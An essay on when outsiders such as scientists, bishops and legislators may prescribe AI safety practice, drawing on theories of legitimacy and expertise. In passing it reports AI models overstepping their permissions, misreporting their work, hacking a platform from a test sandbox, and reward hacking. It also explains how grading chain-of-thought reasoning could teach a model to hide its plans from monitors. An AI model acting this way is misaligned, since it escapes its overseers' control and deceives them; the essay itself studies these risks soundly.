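# When outsiders may tell AI developers how to build safely

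## What does it mean for an outsider to prescribe safety practice?

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many people who have never trained one tell those companies how to do it safely. These people include scientists and bishops, and some can pass laws, but most can only try to persuade. A *developer* is a company or laboratory that trains advanced AI systems, or a person there who does that work. *Safety practice* is what a developer does to keep its systems from causing serious harm, such as testing, containing and monitoring them and setting conditions for their release. An *outsider* is someone who does not build the systems in question. A *prescription* is any statement that developers ought to act in a certain way, whether it is a moral appeal or a binding law.

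Political philosophers have long studied a general version of this problem, political legitimacy. *Legitimacy* (Bagg and Knight, 2014) describes it, at its most general, as the question of why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. AI makes the question harder because outsiders usually know less about the work than the developers they instruct. Developers have nonetheless begun to ask for a kind of instruction from citizens, very few of whom have ever trained a model. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that any move to AI systems that improve themselves autonomously must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

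### From training to release

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer first runs the network over a huge amount of text, and software adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which engineers call *reward hacking*. Many current models also work as *agents*, which run code, use other software and work on one assignment for a long time.

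*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "development" for designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, and "deployment" for releasing it to certain users or using it for real-world tasks. A company can therefore release a model to different degrees, by letting only its own staff use it, selling access to it over the internet, or publishing it for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's path into research, use by employees and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

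Safety practice applies at every stage of a model's development and use, though the mix of safeguards changes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) sorts the company's safeguards into monitoring, which helps staff catch worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely; and security measures, which limit what a system can reach. During training nobody can be confident of a model's alignment, so OpenAI relies on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, closed computing environments that restrict what a model can do. It now holds that developers should train frontier models, the most capable ones, with no live internet access. Later, when a model has users and real permissions, developers have to rely more on alignment. All these safeguards cost money, and an outsider who asks for more monitoring is asking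 others to pay for it. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

Developers also test their models. Company policies typically schedule tests during training and both before and after deployment, and they set conditions for halting, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. But in July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then partly restored access.

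A *safety case* is one way to combine all this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training, proposing that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

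### Three sample demands

Three specific demands make the argument about outsiders easier to follow. They are useful examples partly because they require very different amounts of technical knowledge.

Demand A is that *a developer not release a model until it has shown that the model stays within the scope of its permission.* If a user asks an agent to fix an error in one file, the permission covers that file and probably does not cover the customer database next to it. OpenAI calls this "scope authorization". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had dropped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also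 less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done.

OpenAI's decision to hold a model back after finding a fault fits demand A, but demand A requires more. A developer that looked for faults and found none would still have to show that its search was good enough. That is hard to show, given the failures that surfaced only in internal use.

Demand B is to *let an independent body check the containment of a risky test before the test runs.* Some tests are dangerous in themselves. To learn whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, so a lot depends on the sandbox. (OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.) The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the company's guidelines already call for *red-teaming* the sandbox, which means attacking it on purpose to find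 gaps. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines also call for several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case for a training run, each with a veto. These reviewers all work for OpenAI, so demand B would add one from outside the company.

Demand C is that developers not let automated graders read a model's written reasoning during training. Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Staff and monitoring software read these steps for signs of trouble, since a model that writes down a plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that omits it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes a grader as a language model that reads the transcript of an attempt and produces a score, which then feeds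 into the reward. If the grader sees the chain of thought and marks down suspicious reasoning, training may produce a model that leaves such reasoning out but behaves exactly as before. The chain of thought would then be useless as evidence.

OpenAI's own guidelines contain this rule, so demand C is hardly an imposition by uninformed outsiders. But developers have found it hard to follow. In some of OpenAI's training runs, graders accidentally saw the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during Anthropic's training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two other models. Few people outside the field would have come up with demand C, but most can follow the reason for it once it is explained.

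### Appealing, advising, blaming, commanding

In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Hobbes complained that people confuse commands with counsel because both use the imperative, as in "do this." He distinguished them by the reasons given. A commander expects obedience simply because he wills it, whereas a counsellor argues from the benefit to the person he is advising. Hobbes concluded that a man can bind himself to obey a command, but that nothing can oblige him to follow advice.

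Part of Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel fits AI badly. He thought that a command benefits the speaker and counsel benefits the hearer, but demand B would mainly benefit everyone else on the internet, rather than the inspectors or the developer. His point about grammar holds up better. The sentence "Do not let graders read the chain of thought" can be any of four acts, and each needs a different justification.

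A person who *appeals* gives moral reasons and has no power to compel. Someone appealing for demand C might say that other people rely on those notes to tell whether the system is dangerous, and that the developer owes it to them not to spoil the evidence. An appeal is warranted if its reasons are good, and the developer then has cause to act on them no matter who gives them. Appeals still depend on facts, and this one would fail if it rested on a false premise about graders, so the complaint that outsiders are too ignorant to be worth hearing has some force here. Developers also appeal to each other. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would rather never build AI far beyond human abilities than give up human control to get it, and called on rival companies to commit to the same.

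To *advise* is to ask for some trust, which the adviser's knowledge has to justify. Philosophers use the term *epistemic authority* for knowledge that gives others reason to believe what a person says on a subject. After OpenAI published its analysis of the grading accident, Redwood Research reviewed the evidence that the accident had not damaged monitoring, and mostly agreed with the company. Readers who can check the analysis themselves gain little from Redwood's conclusion, but everyone else has to rely on it, and should do so only as far as Redwood knows the subject.

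*Blaming* goes beyond pointing out that somebody did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Zimmerman's view that to blame a person is to judge that there is a debit in his moral ledger. Blaming requires *standing*, an entitlement to criticise that a speaker can lack even when the criticism is true. Yaure's *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* names three widely recognised conditions: the wrong must be the blamer's business, the blamer must not be a hypocrite about it, and the blamer must not be complicit. After the grading accidents, Redwood wrote that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after an earlier error of the same kind. If OpenAI had written that sentence, it would have been just as true. Anthropic could have replied that OpenAI had made the same mistake, but it would still have had to fix its process. Yaure thinks such replies are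 useful because arguing over who may blame helps both sides understand the alleged wrong.

To *command*, an outsider needs the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes an influential account by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, on which a legitimate command replaces some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh, rather than adding one more. A developer that takes demand C as advice may decide that, for one training run, the gain from grading the reasoning is worth the loss. If demand C were a legitimate law, the developer would no longer be entitled to make that decision. Law already covers some safety practices. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

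Having one of these warrants does not give an outsider the others. Redwood's knowledge of how graders work gives it no right to rule Anthropic, and a legislature can have every right to pass demand C into law even if none of its members could explain it. Confusing these warrants probably causes a fair amount of misunderstanding. For example, "You have never trained a model" is a serious objection to advice, but a much weaker one to an appeal whose facts are correct.

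### A right to rule, and the appearance of one

"Legitimacy" has two senses that are easily confused. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense, in which an authority is legitimate when people believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. In the normative sense, legitimacy is the right to make rules that others have reason to obey. A body can be universally accepted and still lack that right. Political philosophers call such a body a *de facto* authority.

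Both senses apply to developers. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. If employees go along with this and the public uses the products, a sociologist could reasonably say the arrangement has some legitimacy in Weber's sense. That acceptance doesn't settle whether the leadership has the *right* to decide how much risk strangers will bear. The reverse is also possible, since an inspectorate set up to carry out demand B might have the right to issue its verdicts even if developers resented all of them. Its legitimacy would still be in question even if it were not a government, because the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies the standard to all forms of governance, including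 international agencies and local municipalities.

An invitation from a developer counts as acceptance of outside authority. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that society must decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and notes that the company left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments might have. Such a statement would make a future regulator's work easier, but it would give the regulator a right to rule only on a theory like John Locke's, where authority comes from the consent of the governed, and even then only over the companies that had consented.

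Raz argues instead that an authority is legitimate if the people under it would do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. Developers already have reason to keep a dangerous model in its sandbox, so the inspectorate has authority over them if following its verdicts would prevent more escapes than relying on their own judgement. On this view, a body can lose its right to rule because it knows too little. Jean-Jacques Rousseau based legitimacy on the democratic justification of the laws, so on his view a legislature that knows little about sandboxes can more easily be legitimate. On either theory, a legitimate authority can make a poor rule. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, and presumably they can also be legitimate but technically mistaken.

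### A map of outsiders

Outsiders differ in how close they are to the company, which determines what they can find out about a particular system, and in how well they know the technical field, which determines how well they can understand what they find.

| Outsider | Distance from the company | Distance from the field | Most usual act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic computer scientist | Far | Near | Advising |
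| Independent evaluator | Near, while an agreement lasts | Near | Advising |
| Moral philosopher | Usually far | Usually far | Appealing, blaming |
| Bishop | Far | Far | Appealing |
| Legislator | Far, though laws can force disclosure | Usually far | Commanding, with a majority |
| Member of the public | Far, except as a user | Far | Appealing, blaming |

The evaluator's position is the least settled, because the company largely controls it and can withdraw it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but were escorted on site and used company devices that never left the building. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside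 evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot programme that followed in November as much more restrictive. Apollo Research, one of the four groups in that programme, is placing six people inside the company for four months. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

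An academic computer scientist may understand training as well as anyone at a developer but have no access to an unreleased model. Carnegie Council's *Who Decides Who Decides What Conversations Are Allowed About Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) draws a parallel between AI and the period before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when the journalist Gillian Tett and other outsiders struggled to gather enough information to piece together what was happening. It also quotes the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who came to believe that organisers were deliberately keeping him out of key events because he brought up what ethical choices involve. If he was right, philosophers are distant from developers partly because other people exclude them.

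A bishop is far from the field on both counts, as was the pope when he issued his 2026 encyclical. So are most members of the public, but distance from the field is a poor measure of whether a person knows something a developer might need. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company brought in more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, before it launched its GPT-4o model. It drew them from a network that covers many subjects besides computing.

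Insiders can also become outsiders. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until, according to the Carnegie Council, the company fired her over a paper that criticised the use of very large datasets to train language models. She was then an outsider to the company but still had her knowledge of the field.

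## Does technical ignorance disqualify a moral appeal?

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, an open letter to the world's Catholics, that called for protections against the dangers of AI. *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed* (2026), a *New York Times* story carried by the Spokesman-Review, quotes Jeremy Nixon, who thought the encyclical would have little effect on Silicon Valley. Nixon is a founder of AGI House, a San Francisco group house where AI researchers meet, and a former member of Google's central AI lab. He doubted that the Church could work out an independent view of AI. "They couldn't have a position on it, because they don't understand it," he said.

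Taken literally, this is false, since people hold positions on things they don't understand all the time. Nixon presumably meant that the Church could have no position worth listening to. An argument for that conclusion might run as follows:

1. Whether developers ought to do something depends on facts about their systems.
2. People who have never built such systems do not know the facts.
3. Nobody is justified in telling others what to do without knowing the facts it depends on.

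People who have never built AI systems lack many facts that developers have, such as how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips. This ignorance makes them unjustified in telling developers what to do with those systems only if their prescription depends on the facts they lack, and that varies from one prescription to the next.

### How much a speaker has to know

Demand A was that a developer not release a model until it has shown that the model does only what it has permission to do. To make this demand responsibly, a speaker has to know that current models act on other people's files and accounts, that they sometimes go further than the user allowed, and that a developer can test for this. Newspapers had reported all three facts by the autumn of 2026. Because the developer has to supply the proof, the speaker doesn't need to know why a model oversteps or how to build the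 tests, just as a patient can refuse an untested drug without being able to run a clinical trial.

The word "shown" raises a bigger problem, because no number of clean tests can prove that a model will never overstep. Suppose a developer gives its model 3,000 varied tasks and sees no overstep. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 3,000, or one in a thousand, provided the tests resemble real use. A model that carries out a million tasks a day could still overstep up to a thousand times a day. A speaker who demands proof that it will never overstep is therefore asking for a permanent ban on release, perhaps without realizing it. If she would accept some rate of failure, she has to say roughly how low, which depends mostly on how much harm an overstep does and who suffers it.

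Demand B would let an independent body check the containment of a risky test before the test runs. The speaker needs to know that a test can do damage outside the laboratory, which became widely known when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. She doesn't need to know how to build a sandbox, but she needs some reason to think that an outside checker would catch faults that the company's own staff miss. The outside evaluators who spent three weeks at OpenAI in 2026 provided a little evidence for this when they found flaws in its monitoring. Monitoring isn't containment, though, and a speaker who had never heard of that review would be guessing that inspection works for AI as it does for restaurant kitchens. The case for demand B also depends on facts about its drawbacks. Few people would object if a check added an hour to each test, but the case would be much weaker if it added two months or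 gave more people the tools for breaking into computers.

Demand C, that developers not let automated graders read a model's written reasoning during training, takes by far the most knowledge. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that the written reasoning may still contain what training discourages in the answers, such as an intent to misbehave. Grading the reasoning would discourage such content there too, so a developer that relies on the reasoning to block suspicious responses might miss some. A speaker must understand all of this to explain why demand C matters. She also needs to know the demand's limits, because the same paper warns that such monitoring is no panacea.

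She then has to keep up with the evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. It found that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models which think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. If these results hold, it is wrong to claim that reinforcement learning in itself ruins the reasoning as evidence. But they don't justify grading the reasoning, because a developer can do reinforcement learning while scoring only the answers and actions. Even after OpenAI's grading accident, Redwood Research mostly accepted the company's evidence that monitoring still worked. Demand C is therefore a precaution against a plausible danger, and she overstates her case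 if she presents that danger as proven.

An outsider needs less technical knowledge if she asks for less. "Take care not to endanger strangers" requires almost none, but a developer can agree with it and change nothing. This is a real drawback of ignorance, and Nixon could fairly raise it as an objection. Demand A partly avoids the problem because it specifies a result and lets the developer choose the method. The more a prescription dictates the method, the more of the developer's knowledge the speaker needs.

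### Borrowing the facts

Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from experts, not by studying tumours. Outsiders can learn facts about AI the same way, so a lack of technical training doesn't mean they don't know the facts. But relying on experts is harder when the experts disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when he has no opinions about the subject, or none he dares to rely on. John Hardwig had earlier concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks it need not be, and lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

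AI experts disagree about how worried to be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 of them, who fell into two camps: one saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A citizen wondering whether demand B is worth its drawbacks might simply defer to that majority.

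Goldman explains why that could be a mistake. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, and suppose that two experts, *X* and *Y*, both believe it. Write *X*(*H*) for the fact that *X* believes *H*, and *Y*(*H*) likewise. The novice should multiply his odds on *H* by

$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H), \neg H)}$$

Suppose *X* would believe *H* with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. His belief then doubles the odds of *H*, so a novice who started at even odds should now think *H* about 67 per cent likely. If *Y* is equally good and reached the same view independently, her belief doubles the odds again, to four to one, and the novice should be 80 per cent confident. But if *Y* just repeats whatever *X* believes, she is as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right, so the odds stay at two to one, however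 many others also repeat him.

This matters even when followers aren't slavish. Goldman notes that people in the same field very often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few colleagues. That is likely among AI researchers, so the 78 per cent probably represents fewer independent judgements than it seems to. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

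A doctorate in machine learning may also be very weak evidence that someone understands AI safety. Many of the experts in the survey were unfamiliar with specific concepts from the field, and those who were least concerned tended to be the least familiar. But people who already worry have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may have come before the knowledge, and this pattern doesn't show that the worried experts are right.

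Interests are easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice has similar grounds to discount a company's assurances about a model it is about to sell. But he should also slightly discount the claims of people who study AI dangers, because they need funding too, and Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to win funding.

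Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to check. Similarly, before July 2026 few people could judge whether the sandbox around OpenAI's cyber tests would hold. Afterwards, anyone who read the news knew that it hadn't and could look up who had said what beforehand. One correct forecast may be luck, though. Track records also help least with the gravest warnings, because nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting catastrophes that happen at most once.

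A novice can also consider the experts' arguments. He usually can't tell whether their technical premises are true, but Goldman suggests that he can notice when one side answers every objection and the other never manages to. Goldman admits that this can mislead, because a well-coached speaker can look better informed than he is. Overall, Goldman's view of the novice's prospects for working out which expert to trust is mixed.

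A novice who can't settle which camp is right can still learn that competent people disagree and roughly what they disagree about. That may be enough for demand B. If some informed people expect the sandbox to hold and others expect it to fail, having somebody check is reasonable on either view, as long as the check is a small burden compared with the damage a failure would do. A developer could object that you can find experts who disagree about nearly anything, so this reasoning would justify checking everything forever. Goldman's sources of evidence answer part of this objection, because a novice can use them to disregard a dissenter with a bad record and an obvious interest. The rest of the answer has to come from weighing the burden of each check against the possible damage.

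### Learning to talk like a practitioner

Some outsiders get much further than this. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, enough command of its language and reasoning to discuss the work with practitioners without being able to do it. They hold that a group needs both language and practice to develop its understanding, but that an individual can acquire that understanding from the language alone. This language is much more than vocabulary, and people learn it through long conversation with practitioners, in the way a person could learn what tennis involves by living among tennis players.

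Collins tested the idea on himself. He had first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about a decade attending nearly all of their conferences and workshops. He says in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he could not do a calculation, help to build the apparatus or contribute to a paper. For the test, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers without names and tried to identify the physicist. Seven said they couldn't tell, and two chose Collins. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) presented this as a social scientist fooling the judges, but Collins insists that it was no hoax and that he understood the physics.

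He repeated the test in 2015 with eight new questions and more people. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32, giving an average of 27 to three colleagues from their own field, 25 to Collins, 19 to three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as those colleagues, and 17 to two social scientists who knew his work. These tests are very small, and they assess one unusually persistent man who helped design them. But the physicists from neighbouring fields did much worse than the sociologist, which suggests that general scientific training does not replace contact with the specialists. An eminent computer scientist who has never worked on reinforcement learning may well know less about demand C than a journalist who has covered it for years.

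The 2015 test also bears on Goldman's novice. When two ordinary social scientists marked the same answers, they gave every group between 17 and 20 points, and Collins concluded that all experts look the same to the public. If that is typical, comparing experts' technical arguments won't help most of the public much, and they should rely more on the experts' track records and interests.

Interactional expertise is the best reply to "You have never trained a model", because a person who has it can still make reasonable technical judgements. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) notes that peer review and specialist journalism already depend on it. But very few outsiders have it, and it goes out of date. In 2015 Collins thought the physicists had wrongly explained why someone would build a detector underground. He remembered an explanation involving wind and air density that had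 been correct ten years earlier, but the physicists had since found that effect to be small and now gave ripples in the ground as the reason. AI changes much faster, and it is harder to get into because an outsider can't spend a decade talking to people whose employers won't let them discuss their work. Collins and Evans warn against using the term to justify contributions to technical debates by people whose expertise hasn't been established. Someone doesn't gain interactional expertise by reading a lot about AI or attending a day of briefings at a laboratory.

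### How well do developers understand their own systems?

Nixon's objection implies that people in his world understand AI. But Olah (2026), who is one of them and leads a team that studies what happens inside AI models, told a Vatican audience on the day the encyclical came out that these models remain in important ways mysterious even to the people who train them. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, he said that engineers understand an airplane because they designed every part of it and know the physics that acts on it, whereas AI models are "grown".

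His description fits how training works, since engineers don't choose the billions of numbers in a network and can't say what most of them do. Developers know the training method and can measure the result, but often can't explain how the result works, much like plant breeders before anyone knew about genes.

This defeats one version of the ignorance argument. If prescribing safety practice required understanding how a model produces its behaviour, nobody could do it, including the developers, and every internal safety rule would be as unjustified as the pope's. Developers clearly do make some justified rules, so the standard must be lower than full understanding, and some outsiders may meet it.

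Developers know much more about their models than outsiders do. They know how a model was trained, what it did in thousands of tests, and which fixes have already failed. Most outsiders know only what the company publishes, and gaps in the developers' knowledge don't make outsiders any better informed. If no one can say whether a model will stay in its sandbox, a bishop can't either, but he can reasonably ask why the test is going ahead.

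Olah went further and said that computer scientists like himself are not best placed to handle the questions AI raises. His examples included what character to give a model and how it should interact with the world. These are largely questions about aims, so not knowing how models are trained is a weak reason to dismiss someone's view on them. His speech gives much less support to outsiders who want to say how to build a sandbox. He also asked for "informed critics", which partly concedes Nixon's point.

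### Trespassing in both directions

The remaining premise is that nobody is justified in telling others what to do without knowing the facts on which that advice depends. Ballantyne (2018) defends a similar claim in *Epistemic Trespassing*. An *epistemic trespasser* is competent in one field but judges questions in another without the evidence or the skills to interpret it. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this claim and found it was false.

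Trespassing is easy to do by accident because many questions are what Ballantyne calls *hybridised*, meaning that answering them takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. The answer to "Is this model safe enough to release?", for example, depends partly on how likely the model is to do harm and partly on how much risk a company may impose on people who haven't agreed to it. A moral philosopher trespasses on engineering by confidently saying no without knowing how the model did in its tests, and an engineer who confidently says yes after thinking only about the tests is trespassing on ethics.

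Anderson, in *Technologists & Ethicists* (2025), compares the ethicist to someone who has the algebra and the technologist to someone who has the numbers to put into it, so neither can finish the calculation alone. Nixon's interview also went well beyond engineering. He predicted that AI would achieve what many religions claim their gods could, and compared its capabilities to the Second Coming. The standard he set for the Church would have required him to study theology before making these claims.

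Ballantyne considers three excuses that trespassers might give: the other field has nothing relevant to offer, their own evidence already settles the matter, or their skills carry over. Engineers who doubt that ethics contains any knowledge are using the first excuse. Anderson gives them some support by calling the world of ethics a cacophony of conflicting voices. Whether ethicists have special knowledge is a separate dispute, but Ballantyne replies that it is easy to declare another field worthless and hard to know that it is, and even if ethics had no experts, that would not make engineers the experts.

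Moralists are more likely to claim that their skills carry over. A philosopher might think that years of spotting bad arguments equip her to judge a safety case. Ballantyne reviews the psychological research on such transfer and finds it discouraging. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adapted faster when the target's depth changed. Their knowledge carried over because the new problem had the same structure. When the structure differs, or people fail to see that it is the same, skills often don't carry over, and critical thinking in particular doesn't generalise easily. On this evidence, someone who has inspected nuclear plants could probably say something useful about how staff grow used to a danger, which bears on demand B, but she shouldn't assume she can tell whether a particular sandbox is sound.

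Ballantyne's position is less restrictive than it may seem. He objects to confident judgements about another field but not to questions about it, so a bishop who asks how OpenAI can tell that a sandbox will hold isn't trespassing. Ballantyne also allows experts to make conditional claims. A moral theologian can say that *if* grading a model's reasoning teaches it to hide its plans, then developers owe it to the public not to grade that reasoning. This claim stays within her own field and leaves the developer to say whether grading has that effect. A trespasser can also ask a colleague from the other field to test her view before she announces it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only for people who have a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

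Engineers can use all these routes too, and may need them more. A developer can't release a model without deciding how much risk is acceptable, whereas a philosopher who knows nothing about sandboxes can decline to discuss them.

### Checking the argument or trusting the speaker

So far we have asked whether the speaker is justified in making a prescription. The developer who receives it must decide whether to act on it, and the speaker's ignorance may matter little to that decision, because an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Suppose a novelist who knows nothing about AI guesses that training a model on its own notes might spoil the notes, and says that developers shouldn't do it. She has no grounds for confidence, but if her guess happens to be correct, the developer still has a reason to stop.

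A speaker's knowledge matters when she asks others to take her word for something. Goldman makes a similar distinction between two listeners. One accepts a conclusion because he can see for himself that the premises are true and support it, while the other infers from an expert's performance that she probably knows what she is talking about. Advice usually relies on the listener making that inference about the speaker, but a moral appeal doesn't have to.

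The ignorance objection is therefore oddly weak when a developer makes it. The developer is the best placed of anyone hearing a bishop's appeal to check its factual premises, so he has the least need to trust the bishop. If a premise is false, he can say which one. The *Times* story quotes Nixon at some length but doesn't report him identifying any technical error in the encyclical.

The objection is much stronger when the audience is the public, who can't check technical claims. Ballantyne points out that trespassers mislead bystanders and that experts then spend time and money correcting the errors. Pauling's two Nobel Prizes made people listen to him about vitamins. A famous philosopher or a pope who speaks about AI also gets credibility from his reputation in another field, and should be more careful about technical claims in a newspaper than in a letter to an engineer.

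Developers could reply that they don't have time to check every argument, and that an author's knowledge of the field is a sensible way to decide which ones to read. Scientists do this too. In 1996 Joseph Weber, an early researcher on gravitational waves, published a paper claiming a new correlation that supported his old results. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Physicists had stopped believing Weber and saw no need to look. That probably saved them some time, but this kind of filter doesn't test whether a particular argument is sound, and it works badly when an outsider happens to be right. It is also a poor excuse for ignoring an encyclical, or anything else that many people will read, because finding the mistakes is worth the few hours it takes.

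### Where the objection succeeds

Ignorance does the most damage when an outsider prescribes a detailed method that depends on a false belief. A moralist, appalled to learn that models sometimes write down plans to cheat, might propose that developers penalise every dishonest thought during training until the model stops having them. This is the opposite of demand C. It might be good moral education for a child, but a model may only stop writing the dishonest sentences and still cheat. Developers would be right to refuse, however admirable her motives.

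Psychologists call this kind of mistake overzealous transfer. In one study that Ballantyne describes, experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of them gave a number. One boy who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this. The moralist has likewise applied a familiar method to a problem that only looks familiar. She is also unlikely to notice her mistake, because people who know little about a subject tend not to realize it.

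A politician who demands that a company delete the line of code that lets its model hack computers makes a cruder error, because no such line exists. The ability is spread across numbers adjusted during training, and much of it may be the same ability the model uses to repair software. If the demand became law, the company couldn't comply and might have to withdraw a useful product or pretend to have obeyed.

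The objection also succeeds against people who want to be believed on a technical point without giving reasons. If a bishop says a particular sandbox is unsafe and offers only his office as support, developers need not give his word any weight. The objection succeeds against out-of-date premises too, and an outsider who checked her facts two years ago may not realise that her premises are out of date.

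In most of these cases, the speaker can repair the prescription by dropping the method and keeping the aim. The moralist wanted models that do not deceive people. She could ask the developer to show how it would detect a model that had learned to hide its plans. That request does not depend on a false belief about training, and the developer is not excused from answering because she does not know how to build the test.

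## Can developers be left to set safety practice themselves?

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. Someone could therefore agree that a bishop's appeal deserves an answer and still think developers should decide for themselves how to test, contain and release their systems.

### The case for self-government

Developers are usually the first to see a model's faults and new abilities. When OpenAI's pre-release tests missed some failures in the summer of 2026, its own staff ran into them while few other people could use the model. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Cryptographers could respond only because Anthropic told them. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power,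 but it worried them enough that they formed an emergency review group.

Developers can also act fast. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which the network learns from a huge amount of text. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to make these changes. Eleven weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development on 12 September, there was still no new law.

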